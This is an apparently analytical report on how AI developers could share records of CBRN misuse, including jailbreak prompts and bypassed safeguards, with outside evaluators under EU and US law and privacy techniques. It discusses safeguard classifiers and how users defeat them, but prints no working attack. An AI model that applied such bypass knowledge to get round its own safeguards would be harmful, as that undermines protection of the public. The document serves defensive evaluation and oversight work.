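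Companies are likely to withhold more than they should, because a developer takes much of the blame for a leak, while the harm from a poor test is spread across everyone. But a developer that withholds a record can still release it later, whereas a leak is permanent. Lewis and colleagues advise caution when the size of a hazard is uncertain, but they also consider information that clarifies the hazard very valuable. Misuse data can pose an uncertain hazard and also help clarify it, so the balance between caution and sharing depends on the form of the data.

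| Form of data | Most serious danger | What evaluators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw conversations | Dangerous science and users' identities | A way to check how much the model helped |
| Redacted conversations | Clues to a user's identity or to how detection works | Realistic sequences of requests |
| Prompts that defeated safeguards | Immediate use against an unrepaired model | A way to check whether repairs work |
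| Actor profiles | Clues to identity in a small field | Evidence about whom a test should imitate |
| Case reports | Dangerous ideas and unfair suspicion | Realistic scenarios |
| Counts | Gaps in detection, if the numbers are very low | Evidence about which behaviour is common |

Developers have little reason to withhold counts of misuse. Grouping the counts by type of task and combining the smallest categories would remove most of the danger and keep much of the value. Profiles of the people involved are nearly as safe to share if they describe a type of person instead of one individual. Prompts that defeated safeguards are very dangerous at first, but evaluators would lose little by waiting a short time while the developer fixes the safeguards.

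Raw conversations are the hardest to judge because one leak could do permanent harm, yet nothing else in the table would let an outsider check a developer's claim about uplift. The danger also varies greatly between conversations. One in which Claude edited a grant application may contain little that a published paper wouldn't, while one that solves a laboratory problem could be dangerous for decades.

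## What does the law require, allow and forbid?

A developer that judges a record safe enough to share still has to check that sharing it is legal. Reporting laws in the European Union, California and New York apply mainly after someone has suffered serious harm, so they cover hardly any misuse attempts. Privacy and export laws limit what a developer may share voluntarily, and courts have not settled how several of these laws apply to chatbots.

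### What developers must report in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those providers. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, says the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

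The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the reporting deadlines. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. Each period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough.

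The first report covers basic facts, such as the dates, the harm and the model's part in it. The root cause analysis can come later, up to 60 days after the incident ends. This partly meets an objection from the Frontier Model Forum, which warned that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have finished their analysis by then.

The final report would be very useful to a test designer because it must describe the user's inputs to the model, the outputs that led to the harm, and any safeguards that failed or that the user bypassed. But a company only has to write one after a serious incident.

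A blocked request for help with a virus is at most a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies that sign the Code must consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to reassess their safety framework after a sufficiently worrying one. They have to tell the AI Office about a near miss only if it appears to be connected to a serious incident, and then as part of their report on that incident. The chikungunya request may not have been a near miss, because nobody knows whether the research would have led to harm.

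Law firm Latham & Watkins' commentary *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models.

Evaluators don't receive the incident reports, because the AI Office has to keep them confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets and other sensitive information. The one possible route to access is through Articles 91 and 92, which let the Commission demand information from a developer and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. An expert appointed this way might be able to see incident reports, or even misuse data that no company had to report, but the Act doesn't guarantee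 it.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to promptly notify the police or courts if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. This would cover an explicit plan to release a pathogen, but probably not most of the ambiguous research in Anthropic's cases. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot company counts as a host.

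### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

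The kind most relevant to biological misuse is harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do this is by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, so a developer could argue that a model which repeated a published method created no such risk.

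A blocked request doesn't qualify, because it harms nobody. An attack that injured ten people might not qualify either, because the law is unclear on whether the harm itself must exceed the threshold or whether it is enough that the attack could have exceeded it.

California also requires developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer reads about a planned biological attack before anyone is hurt, there may be no critical safety incident yet. Read literally, the law would then let the developer decide whether to warn anyone.

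New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved a revised version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The revised text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California does, so it raises the same doubts. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) is 72 hours after developers know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Their reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

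| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or other serious harm linked to the model | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Same as California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
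| Confidentiality | Article 78 of the AI Act | Exempt from the state's public records law | Exempt from the state's public records law |
| Does a blocked biological attempt count? | Not on its own | No | No |
| Can an outside evaluator see the report? | Possibly, if the Commission appoints the evaluator | Only a yearly summary | Only a yearly summary, if the state publishes it |

California and New York both let officials pass reports to other parts of government, which could include a federal testing body such as CAISI. Neither state's law provides for sending reports to a private evaluator. California's office must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027, and New York's from 2028. The summaries will contain little about misuse if there are few critical safety incidents. The reports may not be very informative either, since both states ask for only the date, a short plain description,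 the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

All three laws make harm the main test for reporting, but evaluators also want to know about cases where a model gave substantial help and no harm has happened yet. In Anthropic's orthopoxvirus case, for example, Opus 5 drafted an entire research application. The published account describes no resulting harm, so the model's help wouldn't by itself have triggered a report under any of the three laws.

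New York could require more reporting without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. The office might use this power to ask developers for yearly counts of serious misuse attempts, although a developer could challenge the rule in court as beyond the office's authority.

In California, employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents have some protection if they believe misuse data reveals a serious danger. If they have reasonable cause, the developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR or SecureBio would have to rely on other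 laws or on the employer's permission.

### Evaluators and audits

The European Code helps evaluators more through its rules on testing than through its rules on incidents. Companies that sign it must have qualified outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, which include CBRN weapons. The Code makes exceptions for models that are no more dangerous than one already assessed, and for companies that search properly but can't find a qualified evaluator.

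The Code lists the information that evaluators should receive, including the model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results. It doesn't mention misuse data, but its glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so companies may have to provide more where the test calls for it. The Code also requires tests to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, which is hard to confirm without knowing what misusers do. An evaluator could reasonably cite both provisions when asking for actor profiles or case reports, though it is unclear whether the AI Office would agree.

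Under the Code, the company also promises not to retaliate against evaluators who test a model after its release, provided they meet certain conditions. They must not intentionally access confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they must collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law allows. These conditions suit a researcher who finds a few user conversations by accident, but they don't authorise a company to give evaluators thousands of them.

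American rules on outside testing are weaker. California requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require developers to involve any outsiders. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would have third parties verify developers' compliance.

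Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. Auditors judging whether a company follows its own safety rules would have good reason to ask for some misuse data, since the company may claim that its filters stop dangerous requests. But the audit requirement does not automatically entitle auditors to read users' conversations, and they would still have to deal with the privacy laws that protect those conversations.

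California and New York also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that claimed its biological filters worked well while its misuse data showed they didn't could face a penalty of up to $1 million in California. The state's lawyers might then demand the data as evidence. This would help keep public claims honest, but evaluators would learn about the data only if some of it came out in court.

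### The Stored Communications Act

The main American privacy law that applies here is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It restricts what companies that provide communication, storage or processing services to the public may disclose about their users. The rules depend on whether the data is the contents of a communication or another record about the user, such as the account's name or login times, and on whether the recipient is a government.

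A company covered by the Act generally may not disclose the contents of communications to anyone. It may disclose other records to a private organisation, but not to an American government body unless an exception or a legal order applies. For example, the Act would let a developer give SecureBio a list of dates when banned accounts were active, but would usually stop it from giving the same list to CAISI. Congress was mainly worried about government surveillance, so the Act is stricter about disclosure to CAISI, even though CAISI may be better at keeping secrets.

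The Act's definition of a government body covers only US federal, state and local authorities. The UK's AI Security Institute would therefore count as a private recipient and could receive account records that its American counterpart could not.

The ban on disclosing contents has several exceptions. A user can consent, although few people attempting misuse would. The provider can disclose what it needs to protect its own rights or property, which might justify warning another company about an attack on both their systems. The police can obtain contents with a search warrant. In an emergency, a provider may, but need not, give contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. This last exception would be very hard to use for designing tests, because that work isn't urgent enough.

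Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. A developer could argue that it is the intended recipient of messages typed to its model, and the Act lets an intended recipient consent to disclosure. Users could reply that they use the chatbot to store and process their own work, as they would an online word processor. But the Act's rules for such services protect contents only if the provider is not allowed to access them for purposes other than storage and processing. A developer whose terms let it read conversations for training or safety research might fall outside those rules.

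Redaction doesn't fully solve the problem, because the Act defines contents as any information about the substance or meaning of a communication. A conversation with the names removed still has substance, and so does a case report. Companies already publish case reports, so their lawyers presumably think this is lawful, but their opinion is not a court ruling. Totals, such as the number of blocked requests in a month, are much safer because they reveal nothing about what a particular person wrote.

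### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data about people in the EU when a company abroad offers them a service. It is broader than the American law because it covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, including the company's own notes about a user.

Under the GDPR, a developer needs a lawful basis for sharing personal data, and for misuse data the most plausible one is "legitimate interests". The developer has to show that it or the recipient has a genuine interest, that sharing the data is necessary for that interest, and that the user's rights don't outweigh it. Preventing biological attacks is clearly a genuine interest. Necessity is harder to show, because a test designer can usually work without knowing who the user was. The GDPR also limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, so the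 developer would have to remove names and account details.

The company must also respect the purpose it collected the data for. It probably collected the conversation to provide a service and enforce its rules, and designing a test for another organisation is a new purpose. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. An academic uplift study would have a good claim to be research, and a commercial audit would have a weaker one. The audit could still be compatible for other reasons, such as a close connection with enforcing the company's rules.

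Article 10 restricts private organisations' use of personal data about criminal offences. A file that calls someone a suspected weapon-maker may fall under this rule, although it is unclear how much suspicion is enough. A developer could reduce the risk by describing what the user asked and leaving out its suspicions about why.

Truly anonymous data is outside the GDPR. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case involving the Single Resolution Board, that data with names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't work out whom it concerns. This could make it much easier to share redacted conversations. But the biosecurity experts who would design the test may still be able to identify a user from the research topic.

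The GDPR has separate rules for sending personal data abroad. A transfer to the UK needs no special contract because the Commission has decided that the UK protects personal data adequately, a decision it renewed in December 2025. American companies can receive data if they join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, but American government agencies can't join. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order doesn't justify a transfer unless there is an international agreement or another ground in the GDPR. One such ground covers transfers for important reasons of public interest, but European regulators interpret it narrowly, and it would suit a warning about an attack much better than a regular supply of test material.

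Fines for breaking these rules can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

### Promises to customers

Developers also have to keep their own privacy promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive business practice. If a developer's privacy policy allows sharing only with suppliers, the police and courts, it covers an independent evaluator only if the evaluator works for the developer as a supplier. That arrangement would solve the legal problem but make the evaluator somewhat less independent.

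A developer could rewrite its policy to mention safety evaluators. This would help with future conversations, but applying the new terms to old ones without users' consent would be risky. A developer that expects to share misuse data in two years should therefore change its terms now.

Contracts with business customers can be stricter. When a hospital or software company uses a model through its own product, European law often treats the customer as controlling the data and the developer as a processor that must follow the customer's instructions. The developer then can't decide on its own to give the conversations to an evaluator. This matters because skilled users may prefer this kind of access. The orthopoxvirus applicant, for example, used a reseller's account.

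Developers could ask business customers to accept a narrow exception for serious CBRN misuse. Customers with trade secrets might refuse, but an exception limited to counts and redacted case reports would be easier to accept than one that covered whole conversations.

### Rivals, exports and lawsuits

Competition law matters most when developers share misuse data with each other. American and European law forbid competitors to coordinate in ways that restrict competition, and detailed usage records could reveal a rival's customers or product plans. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement didn't cover biological misuse data, which is similar. The Frontier Model Forum designed its information-sharing agreement to comply with these laws.

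Under competition law, a joint blacklist would be riskier than shared information. If six companies agreed to ban the same scientist, the scientist could complain of a boycott, so each company should look at the evidence and make its own decision. Giving the data to an evaluator that doesn't sell AI models raises few competition concerns, as long as the evaluator doesn't pass one company's commercial secrets to another.

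Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. American rules cover unpublished technology for developing or producing certain pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment. Emailing it to a British colleague can count as an export, and so can showing it to a foreign citizen in an office in California. Whether the sender needs a licence depends on the technology, the destination and the recipient. The rules generally exempt published information, so sharing a conversation that only repeats a journal article is unlikely to need a licence, but sharing one that contains an unpublished solution to a production problem might.

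Nuclear weapons are a special case because the US Atomic Energy Act classifies information about their design from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. In 1979 the government used this law to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so it is still unsettled how far the government can restrict what private citizens work out for themselves. A developer with a detailed conversation about nuclear weapon design should ask the Department of Energy before giving it to any evaluator.

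Developers also have to consider lawsuits. The Stored Communications Act lets users sue over illegal disclosures, and those who win receive at least $1,000 each. European users can claim compensation under the GDPR. A scientist might sue for defamation if a company wrongly described them as a bioweapons developer. A contract can make the evaluator pay for its own leaks, but a small non-profit evaluator may not have the money.

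Sharing could also create evidence against the developer. If a company gives an evaluator a file on a worrying user, takes no further action, and the user later hurts someone, the victims could use the file to show that the company knew about the danger. New York's RAISE Act doesn't give private people a right to sue over violations, but other kinds of lawsuit are still possible. Under the European Code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary from a group of law firms, leaves open whether this principle will hold in practice. The principle also doesn't cover a file that a company shares voluntarily with an evaluator.

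The Frontier Model Forum observes that legal ambiguity holds back sharing, and these risks are part of the reason. A company's lawyers can always find a law that might apply, and the company rarely faces legal consequences for refusing to share.

### Could a cybersecurity law cover the data?

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed a similar problem for hacking. It lets companies share signs of cyber threats with each other and with the federal government, despite other laws that might forbid it. It also protects companies from lawsuits over that sharing and exempts the sharing from antitrust law. In return, they must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

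Congress let the Act lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Anyone who wants to rely on it for new sharing now has to confirm that Congress has renewed it beyond that date.

Even while in force, the Act fits biological misuse poorly because it covers threats to the security of computer systems and the information on them. A scientist who asks a chatbot about a biological virus doesn't threaten the chatbot's security. The Act also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms, such as using a personal account from a country where the company offers no service.

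Some parts of a case could still qualify. If the operator of a relay network used stolen passwords, a developer could share the passwords' origin and the network's addresses. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The Act covers methods of defeating security controls, but it defines those as controls that protect a computer system, and a biological filter protects the public. A court might or might not accept that a jailbreak manipulates the system in an unauthorised way.

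The government may use information it receives under the Act to prevent a specific threat of death or serious harm, including the use of a weapon of mass destruction. But this provision applies only to information that already qualifies as cybersecurity information, so a developer couldn't use it to justify sharing a biology conversation. Congress could add a category for CBRN misuse, and the existing exemptions would be a reasonable model.

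### One conversation and two requests

A hypothetical case shows how these rules combine. A researcher in Germany uses a personal account with an American company's chatbot and asks for help analysing how a virus adapts to a new host. After 40 messages, a safeguard classifier blocks a request. The company's investigators call the request a misuse attempt but find no evidence of harmful intent. A British non-profit that designs biological tests and an American government agency that tests models both ask for the conversation.

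The three AI laws do not require the company to report the conversation, because nobody has been harmed. The company is free to refuse both requests.

If the company wants to help the non-profit, it could ask the researcher for consent. That would remove most of the privacy problems but also reveal the investigation. Without consent, the company has to decide whether the Stored Communications Act applies. If it does, none of the exceptions clearly allows the company to share the contents. If it doesn't, the company still has to comply with the GDPR. It would need to remove the researcher's identity, document why the non-profit's work justifies the sharing, and check that its privacy policy allows it. The transfer to Britain is then straightforward, unless the conversation contains technology subject to export controls.

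The non-profit would have its own legal duties. If the redacted text still identifies the researcher, British data protection law would normally require the non-profit to tell the researcher that it holds the data. An exception applies if telling the researcher would seriously impair the purpose of the work, but the non-profit would have to justify using it.

The American agency faces more obstacles. If the Stored Communications Act applies, the agency can't receive even the account's login times without a legal order or an exception. A search warrant requires probable cause to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime, so it is poorly suited to an agency that wants to improve a test. The GDPR also makes a transfer to the agency harder to justify than a transfer to Britain.

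| What the company could share | With the British non-profit | With the American agency |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Probably not | Probably not without a warrant or an emergency |
| Redacted conversation | Perhaps, if the Stored Communications Act doesn't apply | Perhaps, if the Stored Communications Act doesn't apply and the researcher can't be identified |
| Login times and other account records | Allowed by American law, but hard to justify under the GDPR | Probably not without a legal order or an emergency |
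| Count that includes this case among many others | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the researcher's next message describes a plan to release the virus at a concert that weekend. The emergency exception would let the company give the conversation to the FBI at once, and the GDPR's public-interest ground would probably allow the transfer. California's 24-hour rule might still not apply, because nobody has been hurt yet.

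Warning the German police directly might break American law, because its emergency exception covers disclosure only to American authorities. But if the company counts as a host, the EU's Digital Services Act would require it to give the German police the relevant information. The safest course would be to tell the FBI everything, ask it to alert Germany, and give the German police as much as American law allows. The non-profit would still have no right to see the conversation.

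## Can evaluators learn from the records without reading raw conversations?

To design a better test, the British non-profit in that example mostly needs to know what the researcher asked for, in what order, and how the model responded, so it might not need the conversation itself. Developers and researchers have tried several ways of sharing this kind of information while keeping the text private. Most of the trials did not involve biological misuse, so they are better evidence that a method can work than of how useful it would be here.

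### Removing names and dangerous details

Redaction is the simplest method. A program deletes names, addresses and account details from a conversation. A specialist then reads the rest and replaces each dangerous passage with a label, such as "asks why an experiment failed". Finally, someone who hasn't seen the original tries to identify the user.

For that last step, a developer could borrow the standard that Anthropic applies to the usage data it publishes. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) uses the UK data protection regulator's idea of a "motivated intruder", a competent person who will search any public source to identify someone. Anthropic assumes that the intruder also has the most capable AI models. For a conversation about virology, the developer should assume that the intruder is a virologist, who might recognise a colleague's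 project.

If each message were labeled, an evaluator could see, without reading the conversation, that a user got stuck at message 40 and came back to the same problem three times. Anthropic's published biological cases don't show individual messages because they are summaries written by its staff.

### Having experts rewrite real requests

An expert who has passed a background check and agreed to secrecy can turn a real request into a safer one. The expert reads the original at the developer's office and notes the type of task, how much the user seems to know and how they asked. The expert then writes a new request that calls for the same kind of reasoning about a less dangerous subject. A second expert checks that the new request is about as difficult as the original and doesn't reveal it.

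Anthropic has done something similar to stop Claude refusing harmless requests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an explanation that the company looks at the topics people discuss, then hires people to write examples in those areas and generates others artificially. Those writers started from topics, whereas an expert who had read the conversation could also reproduce how the user reacted to a bad answer.

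Rewriting requests works better for testing a model's ability than for testing its safeguards. If an expert replaces a dangerous virus in a request with a harmless one, the model may need the same skill to answer, but a safeguard classifier should let the request through. To test the classifier, the expert has to keep the request close enough to the dangerous subject that a good classifier would block it. That makes the request more hazardous to share, so the expert may need to write a separate version for each kind of test.

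### Writing synthetic prompts from a description

An evaluator can also work from a description of the misuse data. The developer might report that most serious attempts came from trained scientists, involved planning and lasted several weeks. The evaluator, or an AI model, then writes prompts that fit the description. No user's text leaves the company, but the prompts can reflect only what the description mentions.

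The best-documented use of this method is a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Neither could give the other the information normally needed to build and check a filter. Much of the NNSA's knowledge about which questions would matter to a weapons programme is classified, and Anthropic had to protect the data in its users' conversations.

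NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then listed signs that separate weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 of these and that the company had avoided real conversations to protect privacy. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

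The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) and Anthropic's own account. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

These figures also imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were concerning. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so the 3.8 per cent of all prompts that the classifier got wrong were the same prompts as the 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts that it missed (0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73). If there were 300 prompts, only about 81 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless prompts would have had a 44 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them (0.99^81). At the same rate, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms in 10 million ordinary conversations. The test was informative about missed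 threats, but it was far too small to show that false alarms would be rare enough.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, where it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. Anthropic wrote that real traffic was "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic prompts, but that the classifier still performed well.

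It gave no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic. The only successful catches it described were of its own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts. They didn't know the classifier was running, which made the test fairer, but they were still easier to catch than a scientist hiding harmful intent would be.

In the nuclear project, the government knew what was dangerous and described it to the company, which built the filter. For biological evaluations, the developer would have to describe its users to the test designer, who already knows a lot about dangerous biology but lacks knowledge of those users. The NNSA's checking step would still be useful. A test designer could send the developer 100 invented prompts, and investigators could mark the ones that resemble nothing they have seen.

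### Summarising conversations by computer

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, finds patterns in conversations without anyone reading them (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024). An AI model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. The system groups similar answers, and another model writes a title and short description for each group. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. A final model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

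To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues gave it almost 20,000 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94 per cent in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Clio is also cheap to run, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

In a pilot in spring 2026, outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions that Clio applied to roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the groups saw only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each. They could publish findings inconvenient for the company. None of them studied chemical or biological misuse, but an evaluator could use the same arrangement to ask what kinds of help people want with biology.

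Some categories did describe misuse. Anthropic shared most of them but withheld those that described how users got round its safeguards. In each study, it redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the categories it reviewed and told the researchers why. That rule is sensible for data meant for publication, but people who test safeguards would want the withheld categories most, so a study for evaluators would need a private version.

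The researchers also had trouble checking their questions. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, and the researchers couldn't read those conversations to find out why. Someone evaluating biological risk would probably find this even harder, because public collections lean towards casual and creative use.

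The categories can also exaggerate danger. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions to the model favour clear descriptions of harm. If the model must say what was wrong with each conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault in all of them. Anthropic advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, and two runs on the same conversations produce different groups.

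How well the system protects users isn't settled. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the pilot's data, and they couldn't identify anyone. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested their own copy of Clio on synthetic medical conversations and found that an outsider who planted conversations in the data could recover a targeted user's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. One of the three researchers works at Google, which has developed a rival system. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but very difficult in practice, because the attacker wouldn't know when a study was running and the planted conversations would have to be included in the random sample. That reasoning is weaker for misuse data, because some of the people in it already run large networks of accounts and have a strong interest in what the company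 knows.

For evaluators of biological risk, Clio's main weakness is that it is built to find common behaviour. In the earlier invented example, with 10 malicious conversations among 10 million, a random sample of 250,000 would have about a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one, and Clio would then drop it because its group would be too small. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. When Anthropic's own safety staff use Clio, they switch off the minimum group sizes and can trace results to individual accounts. That version is much better at finding misuse, but it lacks two of the protections that made the results safe to share.

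### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy replaces Clio's layers of precautions with a mathematical guarantee. A system has this property if its results would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person was in the data. For a system M, any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

A smaller privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 0.5, one person's presence in the data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

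A developer can achieve this for a count by adding random noise. Suppose five users sought a certain kind of help. Adding or removing one user changes the count by 1, so the developer draws the noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8.

The published figure would fall between 0.4 and 9.6 nine times out of ten. About 4 per cent of the time it would be zero or less, and the evaluator might conclude that nobody had asked for such help. The same noise would hardly matter for a count of 5,000, because it would change the figure by less than 0.1 per cent.

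Dividing the count into categories makes the problem worse. If a table had 20 categories with no real cases, about two of them would, on average, show three or more. Regular reports would also need more noise. If the developer published the count every month and wanted the same guarantee for someone who might appear in every report, it could divide the 0.5 equally among the year's 12 reports. The noise in each would then have a standard deviation of about 34.

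A larger ε weakens the protection. With ε = 5, the standard deviation falls to about 0.3 and the count is nearly exact, but one person's presence in the records could make a result 148 times more likely. If the developer set ε at 0.5 but counted each account as a different person, the guarantee would be just as weak for a user with ten accounts.

Better engineering can't solve this, because differential privacy is designed to hide whether any one person is in the data. Evaluators need to know that someone has tried to get help with a particular kind of attack, even if only one person has.

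Differential privacy works for common behaviour. *Urania* (2025) describes a system that groups conversations and summarises them from frequent keywords, with a privacy guarantee that covers the whole process. Google has since used it to study what people ask its image generator to make, as reported in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Popular image requests are a nearly ideal subject because the result doesn't depend on any single user.

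For rare misuse, a developer would do better to give a few evaluators the exact count under a confidentiality agreement. If it also publishes the figures, it can combine small categories, because leaving one out may not hide it. In an example from Anthropic, users' frustration was low in 70 of 100 conversations and medium in 29, so readers can work out that it was high in the remaining one.

### Running the evaluator's program in a secure enclave

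A secure enclave is a locked computing environment in which an outsider can analyze data but can't copy it. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The processor also produces a signed fingerprint of the running software. Before sending anything in, both sides check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed to.

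To let an evaluator analyse misuse data this way, the developer would first give them fake records in the same format as the real ones. The evaluator would use these to write a program, for instance one that counts how often users return to a problem after a refusal. Both sides would approve the program and the form of its results. The developer would then load the real records into the enclave, which would run the program, release the results in the agreed form, and shut down.

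An enclave could also help an outside evaluator check a developer's opinion of how much its model helped someone. The evaluator could load its own AI model into the enclave, instruct it to grade each answer, and receive only the grades. In the influenza researcher's case, the evaluator could compare those grades with Anthropic's judgment that Claude gave limited help, without anyone outside the company reading the messages. The evaluator would first need to check the grading model against human experts on similar material that the experts could read.

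The trials so far were designed to protect tests and models. In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran one with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. The trial therefore didn't protect anything confidential, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

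*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial in which Google DeepMind put one of its smaller commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with prompts that no model had processed before, some of them about CBRN weapons. Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, while AVERI couldn't see the model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test in the same way.

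Both evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that an enclave is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together to break into it. Google provided the cloud as well as the model, and its services helped verify the enclave. Some of Google's code was also too difficult to rewrite in a form AVERI could inspect, and AVERI accepted this.

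With misuse data, the developer would worry most about the results. An enclave keeps the records inside, but a badly written program could print a whole conversation as its result. The developer therefore has to review the program closely or limit what it can release, for example to a table of numbers. The evaluator would have no proof that the developer had loaded every record, because the signed fingerprint covers only the software. A developer could run the agreed program on half of its cases.

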